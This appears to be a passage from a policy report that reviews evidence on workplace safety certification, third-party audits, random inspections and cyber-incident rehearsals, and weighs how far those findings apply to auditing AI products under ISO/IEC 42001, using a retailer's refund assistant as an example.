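In the second year, the certified factories have 40% fewer injuries than the others, but they already had 25% fewer before they were certified. If they had followed the same trend as the others, their rate would have fallen from 45 to 37.5. It fell to 30, and the estimated effect of the certificate is the 20% difference between 37.5 and 30. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the certificate. If a new manager had brought in both the certificate and safer machines, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of the machines.

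*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched US workplaces certified to a safety management standard with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and certification then cut injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%.

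This is the most encouraging result for ISO/IEC 42001, but the sample was fairly small. According to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, the researchers obtained records of just over 1,300 certifications from ten certification bodies. BSI, which sells certification, says the researchers analysed roughly 300 certified workplaces and calls the research conclusive proof of the safety standard's benefits. That claim is too strong, because matching can't rule out differences that the data don't record. The injury figures also come from the employers, so better record-keeping after certification could hide part of the benefit, while pressure to look safe could exaggerate it.

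A certificate can help a buyer choose a safe supplier even if it changed nothing at the firm, because safer firms tend to have one. If a law required every firm to get a certificate, buyers would lose that signal. The only remaining benefit would be any improvement that certification itself causes, which might be smaller for firms that never wanted a certificate.

### Weaker results in other countries

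Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found only a weak relation between certification and safety among 5,147 Spanish firms. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at uncertified firms. A firm's industry and size mattered more than its certification, and the three factors together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents.

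Certification was more common in industries with more accidents, such as construction and metalworking. This finding and the American finding that safer workplaces sought certificates can both be true, because builders may need a certificate more than accountants do, and the safer builders may be the ones who get it.

The fatal accident rate was 0.59 per 1,000 employees in certified firms and 0.05 in uncertified firms. This difference is weak evidence because the average appears to give each firm equal weight. A single death in a certified firm of ten people would add about 0.05 to the certified rate, as much as the entire rate for uncertified firms.

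The Spanish data came from one survey, so the researchers could not see whether a firm's accidents fell after it was certified. They interviewed managers and checked the answers against other records where possible. More than a third of the firms counted as certified, which is surprisingly high given that over a quarter of the sample had fewer than ten employees. Some managers may have claimed a certificate they did not have. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that many firms adopt the standard mainly for their image, which would explain the weak relation, but the survey did not test this.

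The Canadian evidence is stronger because it follows firms over time. Macpherson and colleagues compared 346 Ontario firms that obtained a safety certificate called COR with 310 similar firms that did not, from 2009 to 2020. Injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more in the certified firms, with a plausible range of 16% to 37%. Injuries that did not keep people off work fell no faster in the certified firms. The benefit was concentrated in larger construction firms, and small firms and firms outside construction saw none. Macpherson and colleagues caution that even in construction, unmeasured differences between firms that chose certification and those that did not may explain part of the result. ConstructConnect, a construction news site, quotes one of the researchers as saying that certified firms are significantly larger than the average Ontario builder.

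Studies of COR in British Columbia and Alberta found a smaller benefit, a 12% to 14% greater fall in lost-time injuries, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*. Injury rates also differed between certified firms with high and low audit scores, which suggests that a buyer can learn more from a detailed score than from a certificate that every successful applicant receives.

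The newer standard, ISO 45001, has less evidence behind it. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 pairs of similar Korean factories. Safety representatives at certified factories rated their management higher, but the difference in injuries was not statistically significant. Certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries and the others 0.33, so the study may have been too small to detect a real benefit. It also had no data from before certification.

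### When certification became compulsory

The American chemical industry offers a closer parallel to a law requiring AI audits. Its trade association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members initially had no independent audits, and critics complained that a firm could join and change little. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain outside certification.

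In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) compared accidents at members' plants with those at similar plants, before and after the change, using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. They found no significant effect on accidents, including fatal ones.

They suggest that chemical companies already had strong reasons to prevent accidents, so an auditor would have little to add. They also cite research finding that members cut pollution more than other plants did after certification began. If their explanation is right, outside audits help most with problems a company would otherwise gain by neglecting. The retailer already wants to stop paying refunds it doesn't owe, so an audit should make more difference to the refunds it wrongly refuses.

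### Random safety inspections

Government inspectors can arrive uninvited and impose penalties. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied 409 Californian workplaces that officials had selected for inspection at random. Compared with 409 similar workplaces, their injury rate fell by 9.4% (plausible range 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

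Officials chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list officials had drawn from, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate in its review of the study, which is also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

The same researchers later obtained a truly random comparison from a federal programme that chose by lottery which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8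 fewer injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the result suggestive.

The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. The longer period accounts for some of the difference. The smaller estimate also does not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that were inspected within the next three years, which would make inspections look less effective than they were.

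An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so even by the lower estimate, preventing a serious injury cost roughly $4,250, not counting employers' spending. Johnson and colleagues calculate that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. Visiting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. An AI regulator could not easily copy this approach, because it has no comparable record of which products hurt the most people.

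### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, covering 473 factories.

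Under the ordinary system, factories chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements and found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while auditors had reported about 85%. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

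The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

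Under the new system, auditors reported about 67% of readings as within the limit, and the engineers found about 61%. The gap had shrunk from 29 percentage points to about five, and false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

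Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a typical factory could make that improvement and still be at almost five times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, and air pollution did not fall significantly.

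Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them. New York's hiring law, by contrast, requires no action after a bad audit result.

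Duflo and colleagues introduced the experiment's changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The estimated fall in pollution also partly depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. The engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

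### Companies that rehearse for cyberattacks

The most relevant figure for incident response plans comes from Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a cyberattack were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. If 100 in 1,000 companies that never rehearsed had such an event, about 87 in 1,000 companies that regularly rehearsed would.

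Marsh compared companies' security self-assessments with insurance claims (Recamara, *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*). Response planning ranked fourth of 12 security measures, behind software that detects attacks on individual computers, monitoring of activity logs, and staff training.

Marsh sells cyber insurance and related advice, so it gains if companies take planning more seriously. The finding is also a correlation, and an odd one, because a response plan takes effect after something has gone wrong and should mainly make events less severe. Similarly, fire drills should reduce deaths more than they reduce fires. If companies that hold fire drills have fewer fires, they are probably also more careful with their wiring. The 13% figure may therefore reflect how well the companies are run rather than the effect of rehearsals.

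Marsh's cyber practice leader, Tom Reagan, says in CIR Magazine's *Tabletop drills cut cyber event likelihood by 13%* that planning encourages better security habits and stronger controls. This is plausible, since a company that rehearses a data leak may notice that too many staff can open the data. A quick response could also keep a small break-in from growing into a material event. But comparing companies that chose to rehearse with those that did not can't show how much either effect matters.

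Comparing how long incidents last and how many people they harm would be more useful. Researchers could offer free rehearsals to a random half of a group of similar companies, then compare how quickly the companies in each half contain their next failure.

### The case for applying these results to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 requires much the same things of a company as the safety standards do: find hazards, give someone responsibility for them, check the controls and correct failures. These tasks apply to any kind of hazard, including those from AI products. AI auditors depend on payment from the companies they audit, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits.

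Some AI harms are even easier to study than injuries. The retailer can test its refund checker on randomly chosen customers within weeks, while researchers needed years of data to estimate the effect of a safety inspection.

### The case against

A worker who breaks an arm knows it and has reason to file a claim, while a customer whose refund an AI assistant wrongly refused may believe the refusal was correct. Canadian researchers could count injuries from a public insurer's records, but no similar body collects records of AI harms.

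Safety managers also know much more about causes. They have long known that a guard on a saw prevents amputations, and it will still do so next year, whereas a control on the retailer's assistant may stop working when the supplier changes the model. The repeat measurements in Gujarat would also need adapting. The engineers typically returned ten days after the auditor, and by then an AI product could be running on a different model, so the supplier would have to keep the version the auditor tested available.

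The COVID-19 pandemic gives some idea of how safety systems cope with an unfamiliar hazard. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 1,680 Ontario firms that joined a safety programme just before or during the pandemic with similar firms that did not. Excluding COVID-19 claims, injuries that kept people off work fell by about 10% more in participating firms. With those claims included, there was no significant overall effect. The programme added pandemic topics in 2020 but had not been designed for a pandemic. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic hit some workplaces, such as hospitals, much harder than others. Still, the result is a warning for AI, where new models regularly bring unfamiliar hazards.

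### Where the results carry over

The older studies are most relevant to an AI harm when someone can count it reliably, staff know a control that reduces it, and the product stays the same long enough for a test to remain valid. Someone must also have a reason to act on a bad result. The main harms from the retailer's assistant, and one from its supplier's model, differ a great deal on these points:

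| Harm | Can anyone count it? | Is there a known control? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid in error | Yes, from a sample of conversations | Yes, a check against the order | The retailer |
| Refunds wrongly refused | Yes, if someone rechecks refusals | Yes, review by a clerk | Customers |
| A large leak of customer records | Too rare to count at one company | Yes, restricted access | Customers and the retailer |
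| Help with making a biological weapon | Hardly, since attempts are rare and secret | Partly; safeguards can fail | The public |

Refunds paid in error most resemble workplace injuries, which also cost the company money. Wrongly refused refunds are more like pollution, because the company saves money while other people suffer. For wrongful refusals, the Gujarat results suggest that the retailer needs both an honest auditor and a regulator or customer who will penalise it for a bad report. The studies offer little guidance on catastrophes. Even among thousands of Spanish firms, deaths were too rare for a reliable comparison.

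Even if an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reduced wrong refusals by 20%, as OHSAS 18001 apparently did for injuries, the retailer's total would fall only from 600 a year to 480, still more than three times its limit of 150. Having a clerk review every refusal brings the total down to 120, so a certificate is a poor substitute for the clerk, though it might help the retailer notice that it needs one.

The finding about honest reports should carry over more easily than the finding about pollution, because researchers can test an auditor's accuracy without measuring the harm. New York could randomly assign auditors to half the employers that use hiring tools, pay those auditors from a common fund, and have a second team recalculate a sample of the results from the same applicant data. Within a year or two, the city would know whether auditors chosen and paid by employers report more favorable results.
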